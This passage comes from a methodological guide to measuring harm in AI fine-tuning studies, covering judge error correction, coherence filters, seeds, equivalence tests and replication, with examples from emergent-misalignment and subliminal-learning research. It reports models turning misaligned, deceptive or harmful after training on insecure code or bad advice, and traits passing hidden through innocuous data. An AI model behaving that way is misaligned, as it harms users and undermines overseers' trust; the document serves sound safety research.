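| Deception | 26.9% | 50.0% | 51.4% | 23.1 points | 24.5 points |
| TruthfulQA | 63.5% | 83.0% | 75.5% | 19.5 points | 12.0 points |
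| 240 unfinished sentences | 77.0% | 90.4% | 91.8% | 13.4 points | 14.8 points |

Training on secure code raised the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, so the gap there is much larger when measured against the secure-code control than against the original model. On the other two benchmarks, the gap is slightly smaller against the control. Reporting scores for all three models lets readers make either comparison. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that subtracting the secure-code score can hide damage that secure-code training also causes.

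The researcher can average the judge's scores instead of counting the share below a cut-off. If the average falls by 0.9 on a 10-point scale, one answer in ten may have dropped from 9 to 0, or every answer may have dropped from 9 to 8.1. Only the first case produces harmful answers. In Schreiber and Goldstein's 23 comparisons, the same 7 were significant whether measured by the average or by the share below 3. After correction for multiple tests, 6 were significant by the average and 5 by the share.

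The cut-off matters most when many scores lie close to it. Nadaf counts an answer as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 out of 100. For one fine-tuned model, the judge gave only ten different scores, and more than four-fifths of the answers scored exactly 20 or 30. The misalignment rate was about 28%, but it would have been over 80% if Nadaf had also counted answers that scored exactly 30.

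Researchers can rescore existing answers with several cut-offs. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports results for five cut-offs, from 20 to 40, on 75 training runs. With every cut-off, misalignment fell in more than 96% of the runs, but answers with scores below 20 were less affected. The direction of the effect is therefore well supported, but its size depends on how severe an answer must be to count as misaligned.

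Many studies also drop answers that the judge scores as incoherent. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) normally excludes answers with a coherence score of 50 or less, but in one set of experiments it raises the cut-off to 99. In some experiments it also drops answers that are mostly code. These rules keep gibberish and off-topic text from counting as misalignment. But fine-tuning can change how often a model writes gibberish or code, so the remaining answers may not be comparable across conditions.

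Suppose all the harmless-data answers in the invented study are coherent, but 200 of every 1,000 bad-advice answers are gibberish that the judge doesn't count as harmful. The 240 harmful answers are 24% of all 1,000 but 30% of the 800 coherent ones. Dropping the gibberish therefore widens the gap between the two conditions from 7 to 13 points without changing the number of harmful answers. This much gibberish is realistic, since fine-tuning lowered Qwen3-8B's share of coherent answers by an average of 26.5 points across Domingues and colleagues' 13 datasets.

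Nadaf gives an extreme example from an experiment that changed a model's internal activity instead of fine-tuning it. At one strength, 98.1% of answers were coherent and the misalignment rate was 45.4%. At the next higher strength, only 4.7% of answers were coherent, and the misalignment rate was 5.4% of all answers but 87.4% of the coherent ones. The stronger change therefore seems to reduce misalignment if the rate is calculated over all answers, but to increase it if only coherent answers are counted.

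A study should therefore report how many answers it dropped in each condition and give the harmful-response rate as a share of all answers as well. It can also give the rate with every dropped answer counted as harmful, which is 44% in the gibberish example.

### How judge errors shrink or create a difference

A judge's sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that it labels harmful, and its specificity is the share of harmless answers that it labels harmless. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard formula for the judged rate, where θ is the true rate:

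$$p = \text{sensitivity} \times \theta + (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - \theta)$$

If a judge has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, a true rate of 17% appears as 19.5% and a true rate of 24% appears as 25.4%. The 7-point difference shrinks to about 6 points because the judge's errors scale every difference by 0.90 + 0.95 − 1, or 0.85, a factor called Youden's J.

Judge errors distort ratios much more when harm is rare. With the same judge, true rates of 0.2% and 7.5% appear as 5.2% and 11.4%. The difference shrinks only from 7.3 to 6.2 points, but the ratio falls from 37.5 to 2.2, because most of the answers the judge labels harmful in the safer condition are false alarms.

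The more serious problem is a judge that penalises a writing style that only one condition teaches. Suppose the judge wrongly labels 10% of harmless answers as harmful in the bad-advice condition, but only 5% in the other. If both conditions have a true rate of 17%, the judged rate is 23.6% in the bad-advice condition and 19.5% in the other. The apparent difference of about 4 points comes entirely from the judge's errors.

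Training more models doesn't remove this bias, and it makes the false effect look more convincing. With a standard deviation of 3 points and 20 runs per condition, the standard error of the difference is about 0.95 points, so the false effect would typically be more than four standard errors from zero.

Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives an exact formula. If f is the share of harmless answers that the judge labels harmful and m is the share of harmful answers that it misses, its error in one condition is

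$$b = f(1 - \theta) - m\theta$$

The error in the measured difference is b for one condition minus b for the other. A judge's overall accuracy does not show whether the two values are equal.

Crayton tested this with conversations about films, cities and scientists that don't exist. The conditions were different follow-up prompts, such as a neutral request to reconsider or a confident claim that the film is real, but the formula also applies to fine-tuning. In a sample of 288 responses, the automatic scorer had an F1 score of 0.916, where 1 is perfect. It wrongly flagged between 2.6% and 33.3% of acceptable responses across the six conditions, but with so few responses per condition, the variation was not statistically significant (p = 0.105).

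The clearer evidence comes from 300 matched cases, where one kind of pressure increased false claims by 9.3 points according to the automatic scorer and by 2.3 points according to a second model used as the reference. The difference between the two estimates was 7.0 points, with a 95% interval of 1.3 to 12.8. The reference was also a language model, so the study shows that the estimates differ but not which is right.

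Human labels are a better reference if the labelers don't know which model wrote each answer. Chang and colleagues had two authors label 1,200 responses without seeing the judge's labels, the model's identity or each other's work. Sharing a pretraining run raised the correlation between two models' failures by 0.203 with the judge's labels and by 0.156 with the human ones. The effect was still present with human labels, though the judge may have exaggerated it.

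Using several judges is a cheaper check. On the AILuminate items, Messing estimates that using three judges and three prompt wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%. But judges can make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't prove they are right.

### Correcting a judged rate

If the researcher knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, the formula for the judged rate also works in reverse. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, along with an interval that allows for uncertainty about the judge:

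$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

A judged rate of 25.4% becomes (0.254 − 0.05)/0.85, which is 24%.

The researcher has to estimate both error rates from hand-labelled answers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 labelled pairs of review comments to check a judge that decides whether two comments make a similar point. On these pairs, the judge had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. The paper calculated its intervals by resampling the reviewed papers and drawing new values for the judge's two error rates each time.

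With few labels, the correction can produce impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated specificity on one dataset from only three labels, and three of its four corrected rates for that dataset were below zero. In Crayton's study, with 48 labelled responses per condition, correction reduced one difference from 11.3 to 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7.

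*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that estimating a judge's error rates once and applying them to every model can give badly wrong results. On biology questions with known answers, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers (J = 0.09) than Qwen's (J = 0.38).

| Method | Gemma minus Qwen | 95% interval |
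|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | |
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made the error much worse, and its interval still excluded zero. Prediction-powered inference starts from the hand-labelled answers for each model and uses the judge's other labels only as far as they improve precision. It found the right direction but overstated the difference. When J is low or differs between models, Fiedler advises weakening the claim instead of looking for a correction that gives a better result.

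A fine-tuning study should therefore label answers from every condition, preferably from several runs of each. With the 90% and 95% judge, the researcher could measure the judge's average error in each condition and subtract it. If the labelled answers are independent, 100 labels per condition add a standard error of about 3.5 points to the difference, more than the 2.4 points from variation between runs. With 500 labels per condition, the added error falls to about 1.5 points.

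### A checkpoint that is "safe" because p is at least 0.05

A non-significant result can mean that there is no effect, or that the study was too small to detect one. Schreiber and Goldstein's proposal for avoiding emergent misalignment depends on this distinction. They suggest stopping training before misalignment appears. To find the stopping point, they work backwards from the last checkpoint until the insecure-code model is no longer significantly worse than the secure-code model, treating a checkpoint as safe if p ≥ 0.05.

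With this rule, a weaker test makes more checkpoints safe. Suppose the insecure-code model is truly 0.5 points worse on the 10-point scale, and single scores have a standard deviation of 3 points. If the responses are independent, the chance that the rule calls this checkpoint safe depends on the number of responses:

| Responses per model | Chance of being called safe |
|---|---|
| 80 | 82% |
| 240 | 55% |
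| 720 | 11% |
| 2,880 | Almost 0% |

Searching through checkpoints for one that passes makes it more likely that a harmful one will. With 240 responses per model, the chance that at least one of three equally harmful checkpoints passes is 91% if their results are independent. Checkpoints from one run resemble each other, so the real figure would be lower, but still above the 55% chance for a single checkpoint.

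Some of the study's comparisons seem to have used far fewer than the planned 720 responses per model. With one seed, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base was 1.34 points worse after training on insecure code, with a p-value of .205, which implies a standard error of about 1.06 points. With 720 responses per model, the standard error would be at most 0.26, because scores from 0 to 10 can't have a standard deviation much above 5. At least one of the two models must therefore have had fewer than 50 scored responses, likely because the paper excludes responses that contain code. The paper counts this result as no misalignment, although the estimated difference is larger than either significant difference for Qwen3-235B.

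The evidence for early stopping is stronger where the estimated difference itself is small. For one seed of DeepSeek-V3.1, the difference stays near zero until step 8 of 40, when the model has learned 93% of the coding task, and then grows sharply. Under a better rule, a checkpoint would count as safe only if the upper end of the interval for the difference were below a limit chosen in advance. A smaller test set would widen the interval, so fewer checkpoints would count as safe.

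### Equivalence tests

In an equivalence test, the researcher chooses a margin before seeing the results: the largest difference too small to matter. The test then checks whether the data rule out a difference beyond that margin in either direction. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin on both sides of zero.

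Suppose a test of a new training-data filter finds a difference of only 0.5 points between conditions, with three runs per condition and a standard deviation of 3 points. The 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from −4.7 to 5.7 points. The difference is far from significant, but the interval extends beyond an equivalence margin of 2 points in both directions, so the result doesn't show that the conditions are equivalent.

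Showing equivalence usually takes many runs. The table gives the number needed for an 80% chance of success if there is truly no difference.

| Margin | Runs per condition |
|---|---|
| 2 points | About 40 |
| 3 points | About 18 |
| 5 points | About 7 |

A safety researcher may only need to rule out an increase in harm. A one-sided test checks only the upper limit, which reduces the number of runs needed for a 2-point margin from about 40 to about 29.

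The equivalence margin should be based on how much harm matters, in percentage points. A margin in standard deviations brings back the problem of which standard deviation to use. The unit of analysis can also change the result. Nadaf tested whether editing a model's weights reduced misalignment more than it reduced the model's ability to portray a bad character, with a margin of 0.4 standard deviations. The interval ran from −0.33 to 0.14, inside the margin, when the analysis treated 195 rows as the units, but it extended beyond the margin when the units were 75 prompt clusters. Nadaf therefore claims only that the test found no difference, not that any difference must be small.

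A null result also needs evidence that the treatment worked as intended. Domingues and colleagues found that the misalignment rate of Qwen3.8-27B barely changed, going from 13.5% to 13.7%. They checked that training had converged and that the adapters were active during testing. They also suggest that their method may explain the result, because only 16 of the model's 64 layers use standard attention and the adapters left the corresponding parts of the other 48 unchanged. The result is good evidence about this adapter set-up, but the model might respond differently to full fine-tuning.

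### When no harmful answer appears

If a model gives no harmful answers in a test, its true rate of harmful answers could still be above zero. With n independent answers and a true rate of p, the chance of seeing no harmful answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n. For 100 answers, the bound is about 3%. The Wilson interval given earlier has a slightly higher limit, 3.7%, because it is two-sided.

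The right n again depends on the claim. Nadaf's main experiment found no misalignment in 2,100 answers, which puts the upper bound on the misalignment rate at 0.14% for those models on those prompts. For new prompts of the same kind, n is the number of prompt clusters, 83, and the bound is 3.6%.

For a claim about a recipe, each training run is one observation. If three runs all turn out safe, up to 63% of the recipe's runs could still be unsafe, at 95% confidence. With ten safe runs, the bound is 26%. These figures use the exact formula because the 3/n approximation is too rough for so few runs.

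The 3/n bound also assumes that the judge recognises every harmful answer. If it catches only 90% of them, the bound rises to about 3.3/n. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that found only about a fifth of the problem patterns in a customer-facing AI agent's conversations. At that sensitivity, the bound would be about 15/n. If nobody has measured the judge's sensitivity, a judged rate of 0% sets no upper bound on the true rate.

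A null result applies only to the kinds of questions tested. Domingues and colleagues asked models trained on either insecure code or incorrect maths the eight original emergent-misalignment questions, and the average misalignment rate was 0.00 for both datasets. But on a broader benchmark, training on insecure code increased discrimination by 0.18 of the maximum possible increase, and training on incorrect maths increased deception by 0.31 on the same scale.

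## Replicating a finding and reporting it so that others can check it

Even a much larger version of the invented study would leave some doubts. The effect could depend on one dataset, one base model or one judge. It could also come from some difference between the two datasets other than the quality of the advice. Each kind of replication can remove only some of these doubts.

### What each kind of replication tests

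| What changes | Doubt it removes | Main doubt it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| New answers from the same checkpoint | The score came from a lucky draw of answers | The training run was unusual |
| New training seed | The training run was unusual | The result depends on these training examples |
| New sample of training data | The result depends on these training examples | All samples share a feature such as length or format |
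| New base model | The effect is peculiar to one model | The prompts or the judge create the effect |
| New prompts and judge | The prompts or the judge create the effect | The original team made an error or an unreported choice |
| Independent team | The original team made an error or an unreported choice | The new team copied a flaw along with the code or data |

Fraser and colleagues use "repeatability" for testing the same model again and "reproducibility" for training it again with a new seed. Testing again takes little compute, so researchers often do only that.

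*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a fine-tuning study, treats a new seed as a control condition because it shows how much scores change when the recipe stays the same. The variation between training runs was roughly twice as large as the variation behind the usual error bar. If this ratio compares standard deviations, the correct standard error for a single model is √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2, times the usual one.

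Two runs can have the same score and still behave differently. In Hoque and Hossain's study, two models that differed only in their seed both had an error rate of 3.9%, but they disagreed on 17 of the 1,000 questions. Researchers who want to claim that a recipe makes a model unsafe on particular prompts therefore need to compare results prompt by prompt.

A researcher can change the training data and the seed together. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives each of its three seeds a different data order and a different subsample. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), each seed also changes the split between training and test tasks. The spread between such runs reflects all these sources of variation, but it doesn't show how much each contributes.

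Changing the prompts or the judge can reverse a conclusion. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on school maths problems. The same judge rated the fine-tuned model less harmful than the original on SORRY-Bench but more harmful on another set of harmful requests. When they fine-tuned a smaller Llama model on general instructions, one judge labelled fewer answers harmful after five epochs than after one, while another labelled more answers compliant.

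### Five seeds and one dataset per trait

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though those outputs never mention it. The original study by Cloud and colleagues relied mainly on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which researchers can no longer fine-tune. In September 2026, a team at the University of Zurich repeated the study's animal experiment on open models in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*.

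The team told a "teacher" model to love a particular animal and had it continue sequences of random numbers. After filtering out references to the animal, they fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of these sequences. They then asked the student for its favourite animal with 50 different prompts, 100 times each. They trained a control student on sequences from a teacher without that instruction. They trained five seeds per condition on each of three models. They also added actors and politicians as traits, and chess moves as a second kind of data.

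Qwen2.5-7B showed the strongest effect. After training on data from a teacher that loved Donald Trump, it named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. Gemma 3 4B showed a weaker effect and Ministral 8B showed almost none for any trait, a difference that more seeds on Qwen alone could not have revealed.

The five students for each trait all learned from the same 10,000 examples, so their 95% intervals leave out the variation from generating another dataset. Suppose a new dataset shifts a rate with a standard deviation of 2 points and a new seed shifts it with one of 3 points:

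| Design | True standard error | Standard error estimated from the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Five seeds on one dataset | 2.4 points | 1.3 points |
| Five seeds, each with its own dataset | 1.6 points | 1.6 points |

Both designs need five training runs, so the better one adds only the work of generating more data.

The missing variation between datasets matters most for claims about single animals. Each animal had its own dataset, so a test that treats animals as the observations would include this variation. But an odd result for one animal, such as Qwen naming dogs less often after training meant to promote them, could come from one unusual dataset. It could also come from a change in how Qwen answered, since the share of valid one-word answers about animals fell from about 99% to 50% after this training.

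The team reused the original code with few changes. This made the replication easier, but any mistake in the shared code would affect both studies.

### Surface features of the training data

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied whether good data can reverse emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. At regular intervals, they collected 50 answers to each of the eight original emergent-misalignment questions.

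The model became misaligned in the first phase and recovered after only 40 safe examples. It then stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice, as if the safe data had made it resistant. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the team matched the lengths and repeated the training, the risky advice made the recovered model misaligned again. The paper is less clear about whether the recovery was still fast. Its abstract reports that rapid recovery largely disappeared, while a figure caption describes recovery soon after the change.

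The study used one base model and does not report how many seeds it used, so its exact rates are uncertain. More seeds would have made the rates more precise but would not have revealed the problem with length, because every run would have used the same long safe answers.

The invented study could have the same flaw. Suppose the bad-advice answers are shorter than the harmless ones, and training on short answers raises the harmful-response rate by 4 points whatever their content. Only 3 of the 7 points would then come from the advice being bad. With 100 runs per condition, the 95% interval would run from about 6.2 to 7.8 points, but it would precisely estimate the combined effect of bad advice and short answers.

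To separate the two, the researcher can train four conditions: good and bad advice, each with short and long answers. With three runs per condition, this design estimates the average effect of bad advice as precisely as a two-condition study with six runs per condition. Both designs use 12 runs, but the four-condition study also measures the effect of length. Finding out whether the effect of bad advice depends on length would take more runs.

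In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) changed the format of the training data while keeping its content. They rewrote bad medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences as code, and insecure code as advice. One training example about taste in music became a Python function that returns the same sentence. This reduced misalignment in every model and dataset they tested, by an average of 52.5%, apparently relative to the original rate.

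This is good evidence that format matters, because the result recurs across models. The size of the effect is less certain, because the paper doesn't report how many seeds were used for this comparison, and rewriting advice as code also changes its length and wording. The misalignment rate also counts only coherent answers, so a model that learned to reply in code might seem safer because fewer of its answers are counted.

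Datasets that share a format can also look like independent confirmations when they aren't. Earlier studies found that models misaligned by different datasets share a direction, a pattern in their internal activity that researchers can remove to reduce misalignment. But those datasets all consisted of advice. When Li and colleagues compared an OLMo model trained on bad medical advice with one trained on insecure code, the similarity between their directions averaged −0.04, where 1 means identical. The medical model's misalignment rate fell from 4.5% to 1.3% when its own direction was removed, but rose to 15.3% when the insecure-code model's direction was removed instead.

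Li and colleagues also found that prompts more similar to the training data, measured inside the base model, produced more misalignment. The correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and misalignment averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. It is probably weaker for single prompts, because Li and colleagues averaged groups of up to 20 prompts before calculating it and reported the layer of each model that gave the best result. Still, two teams that write different safety prompts should expect different misalignment rates from the same model.

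### Comparing conditions at the same capability

Training settings can also be a confound. If one condition trains for longer or at a higher learning rate, its model may be less safe because it learned more from its data, not because the data is worse.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that researchers should choose a capability goal, such as accuracy on the fine-tuning task, and compare safety at that goal. They point out that two well-known methods for preserving safety, SaLoRA and SafeLoRA, were tested with different layers, learning rates, numbers of epochs, harmful questions and judges. Practitioners normally choose such settings by how well the model does its task, so a comparison at arbitrary settings may describe models nobody would use.

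Their own results for Llama-3.1-8B show how much the choice matters. SafeLoRA adjusts an ordinary LoRA adapter after training to preserve safety.

| Method and checkpoint | Maths accuracy | Harmful after maths training | Science accuracy | Harmful after science training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA, most accurate | 68.5% | 6.9% | 74.1% | 3.6% |
| SafeLoRA, most accurate | 67.8% | 3.2% | 69.9% | 6.7% |
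| SafeLoRA, least harmful | 49.7% | 2.5% | 67.7% | 3.3% |

After maths training, SafeLoRA more than halves the harmful-response rate with almost no loss of accuracy. A paper that reported only the harmful-response rate of the least harmful checkpoint would show a slightly lower rate but leave out a 19-point loss of accuracy. After science training, SafeLoRA looks slightly safer than ordinary LoRA at its least harmful checkpoint, but nearly twice as harmful at its most accurate one. These are single checkpoints chosen from many, without repeated seeds, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

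Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, give another reason to match models on how much they have learned. In most of their experiments, misalignment rose as the training loss fell, that is, as the model got better at predicting the training answers. They note that many claims about which data causes the most misalignment are made without accounting for settings such as the learning rate. They also tried several learning-rate schedules, looking for runs that learned the data equally well but stayed better aligned. The largest difference in alignment they found between such runs shrank as they added evaluation questions, which suggests that it was mostly noise.

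But a capability goal doesn't suit every study. Vishnubhotla and colleagues could not set one for Alpaca, because general instruction data has no standard test of accuracy. The invented study has a similar problem, since a model that learns bad medical advice well should get worse at medicine. The researcher could match the training loss instead, but one dataset may be harder to predict than the other.

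Several checkpoints may also meet the same goal with different levels of safety, because models quickly reached high accuracy on the easier tasks while their harmfulness kept changing. Matching checkpoints by how much the model has learned can also hide a real risk. If a model learns bad advice faster than harmless advice, a user who follows the same recipe with both will get a less safe model from the bad advice, and a comparison at equal learning would remove part of that difference.

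Fraser and colleagues advise changing only one variable at a time, but this isn't always possible. With a batch size of 50 and three epochs, 5,000 examples take 300 training steps and 10,000 take 600. Giving both conditions 600 steps means the smaller dataset gets six epochs. The researcher should choose in advance whether to match epochs, steps or capability for the main comparison, and plot the harmful-response rate against capability for the other checkpoints.

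### Published recommendations

Conferences have asked for some of this information for years. The *Reproducibility Checklist* for NAACL 2021, a computational-linguistics conference, asks for the exact number of training and evaluation runs and the method of choosing training settings. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2021) introduced a similar checklist, and ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing service for computational linguistics, based its own largely on the NeurIPS checklist.

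The current NeurIPS checklist (2026) asks authors to state which sources of variability their error bars capture, how they calculated the bars, and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error. It doesn't require any particular source, so a paper can answer "Yes" with error bars that cover only the choice of prompts. Authors can also answer "No" if they explain why. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026) answers "No" on the grounds that repeating full pretraining runs is often too expensive.

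*Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026) is a good example of how to report a study with one run per condition. It states that each configuration ran once with seed 42, and that the intervals come from differences between fixed outputs and don't describe variation across training runs.

In *standard error of what now* (2025), the machine-learning researcher Ben Recht objects to the growth of these rules. In 2021, the checklist had one line on error bars, which Recht considers reasonable, since it helps to know whether a result is stable. By 2024, it had a paragraph on normal approximations and types of error bar. Recht sees no evidence that this improves papers, and suggests that with a 15-question test, researchers should just look at the answers. In *metascience of pull requests* (2025), Recht supports only one mandate, stronger norms of openness about code, data and models.

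Reading a model's answers is enough to show that it can do something, but not whether another training run would produce the same behavior. Publishing the labels from every run helps more with this problem than detailed rules about error bars, because others can then redo a faulty analysis. However, it can't make up for training too few runs.

Recommendations and practice differ on the number of seeds:

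| Source | Number of seeds | What the seed changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fraser and colleagues | 5 used | Fine-tuning run |
| *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* | 3 used | Data order and subsample |
| *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, language-model experiment | 10 used for the new method, 5 for each baseline | Run and choice of tasks |
| *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, reinforcement-learning experiment | 30 used for the new method, 10 for each baseline | Run and choice of tasks |
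| NeurIPS | No number specified | Authors must state it |

Smaller differences between fine-tuning recipes take more runs to detect. In the earlier power calculation, five runs per condition were enough for a 7-point difference, but a 3-point difference needed 17. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) recommends one seed when an effect is small and in the expected direction, and at least five when it is large or surprising. But its seeds choose random parts of a finished model to switch off as a control, and the expected result is almost no change.

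Fraser and colleagues ask reviewers to consider whether five runs of one model would be more useful than single runs of five models. Five runs are better for a claim about that model, but single runs of five models are often better for a claim about models in general.

A careful replication may find no effect. The NeurIPS (2026) reviewing guidelines list negative results as a separate type of contribution, which gives authors a reason to submit such findings.

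### What an author should report

1. Give the number of training runs, prompts and responses separately. For the invented study, this is three runs per condition, 100 prompts and ten responses per prompt from each run. "6,000 observations" hides all three.
2. State what each seed changed and what stayed fixed, including the dataset and the base model.
3. List the harmful-response rate of every run, and explain any run left out.
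4. Report the difference between conditions with a run-level interval, and state what the interval covers. The invented study could write: "The interval covers variation between training runs on these prompts. It does not cover new prompts, datasets or base models."
5. Compare the conditions on answer length, format, training steps, final loss and capability, and give the rule for choosing the checkpoint.
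6. Release a table with one row per answer, giving the condition, run, prompt, paraphrase group, response number and judge's score, and whether the analysis dropped the answer. If the text is too dangerous to publish, the labels alone still let others recalculate the results.
7. Release the training code, the judge's instructions and, where it is safe, the datasets and adapters.

### How a reviewer can check a pooled p-value

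Suppose a paper on the invented study reports only that bad advice raised the harmful-response rate from 17% to 24%, with 3,000 answers per condition and p < 0.001.

1. Recalculate the test from the totals. The earlier pooled test put the difference at 6.7 standard errors. This fits the reported p-value and suggests that the authors treated every answer as independent.

2. Find the number of training runs. The 3,000 answers could come from one model or from several. If each condition has only one, the paper supports only a checkpoint claim.

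3. If the paper gives the number of runs but not their rates, calculate how much the rates could vary before the result stopped being significant. For a difference δ and S runs per condition, the largest standard deviation is

$$s_{\max} = \frac{\delta}{t\sqrt{2/S}}$$

where t is the significance threshold for 2S − 2 degrees of freedom. For a 7-point difference, this gives:

| Runs per condition | Largest standard deviation that keeps p below 0.05 |
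|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 points |
| 3 | 3.1 points |
| 5 | 4.8 points |
| 10 | 7.4 points |

With three runs, the limit is 3.1 points. Published safety studies suggest standard deviations of about 1 to 5 points, so the result could easily lose its significance. This gives the reviewer a specific reason to ask for each run's rate.

4. Redo the test when the rates arrive. In the invented study, their standard deviation is 3 points in each condition, just below the limit, so the result is only just significant (p = 0.046).

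5. Look for differences that all the runs in a condition share. The reviewer can ask for the average answer length in each dataset, the number of training steps and the share of answers dropped, and read some answers from both conditions.

6. Ask for a claim that fits the evidence. The authors could write that the three bad-advice models gave more harmful answers than the three harmless-data models on these prompts, and that this is weak evidence about the recipes. To support the stronger claim that bad advice makes this base model less safe, they could train at least five new runs per condition, each on a newly drawn dataset with matched answer lengths.
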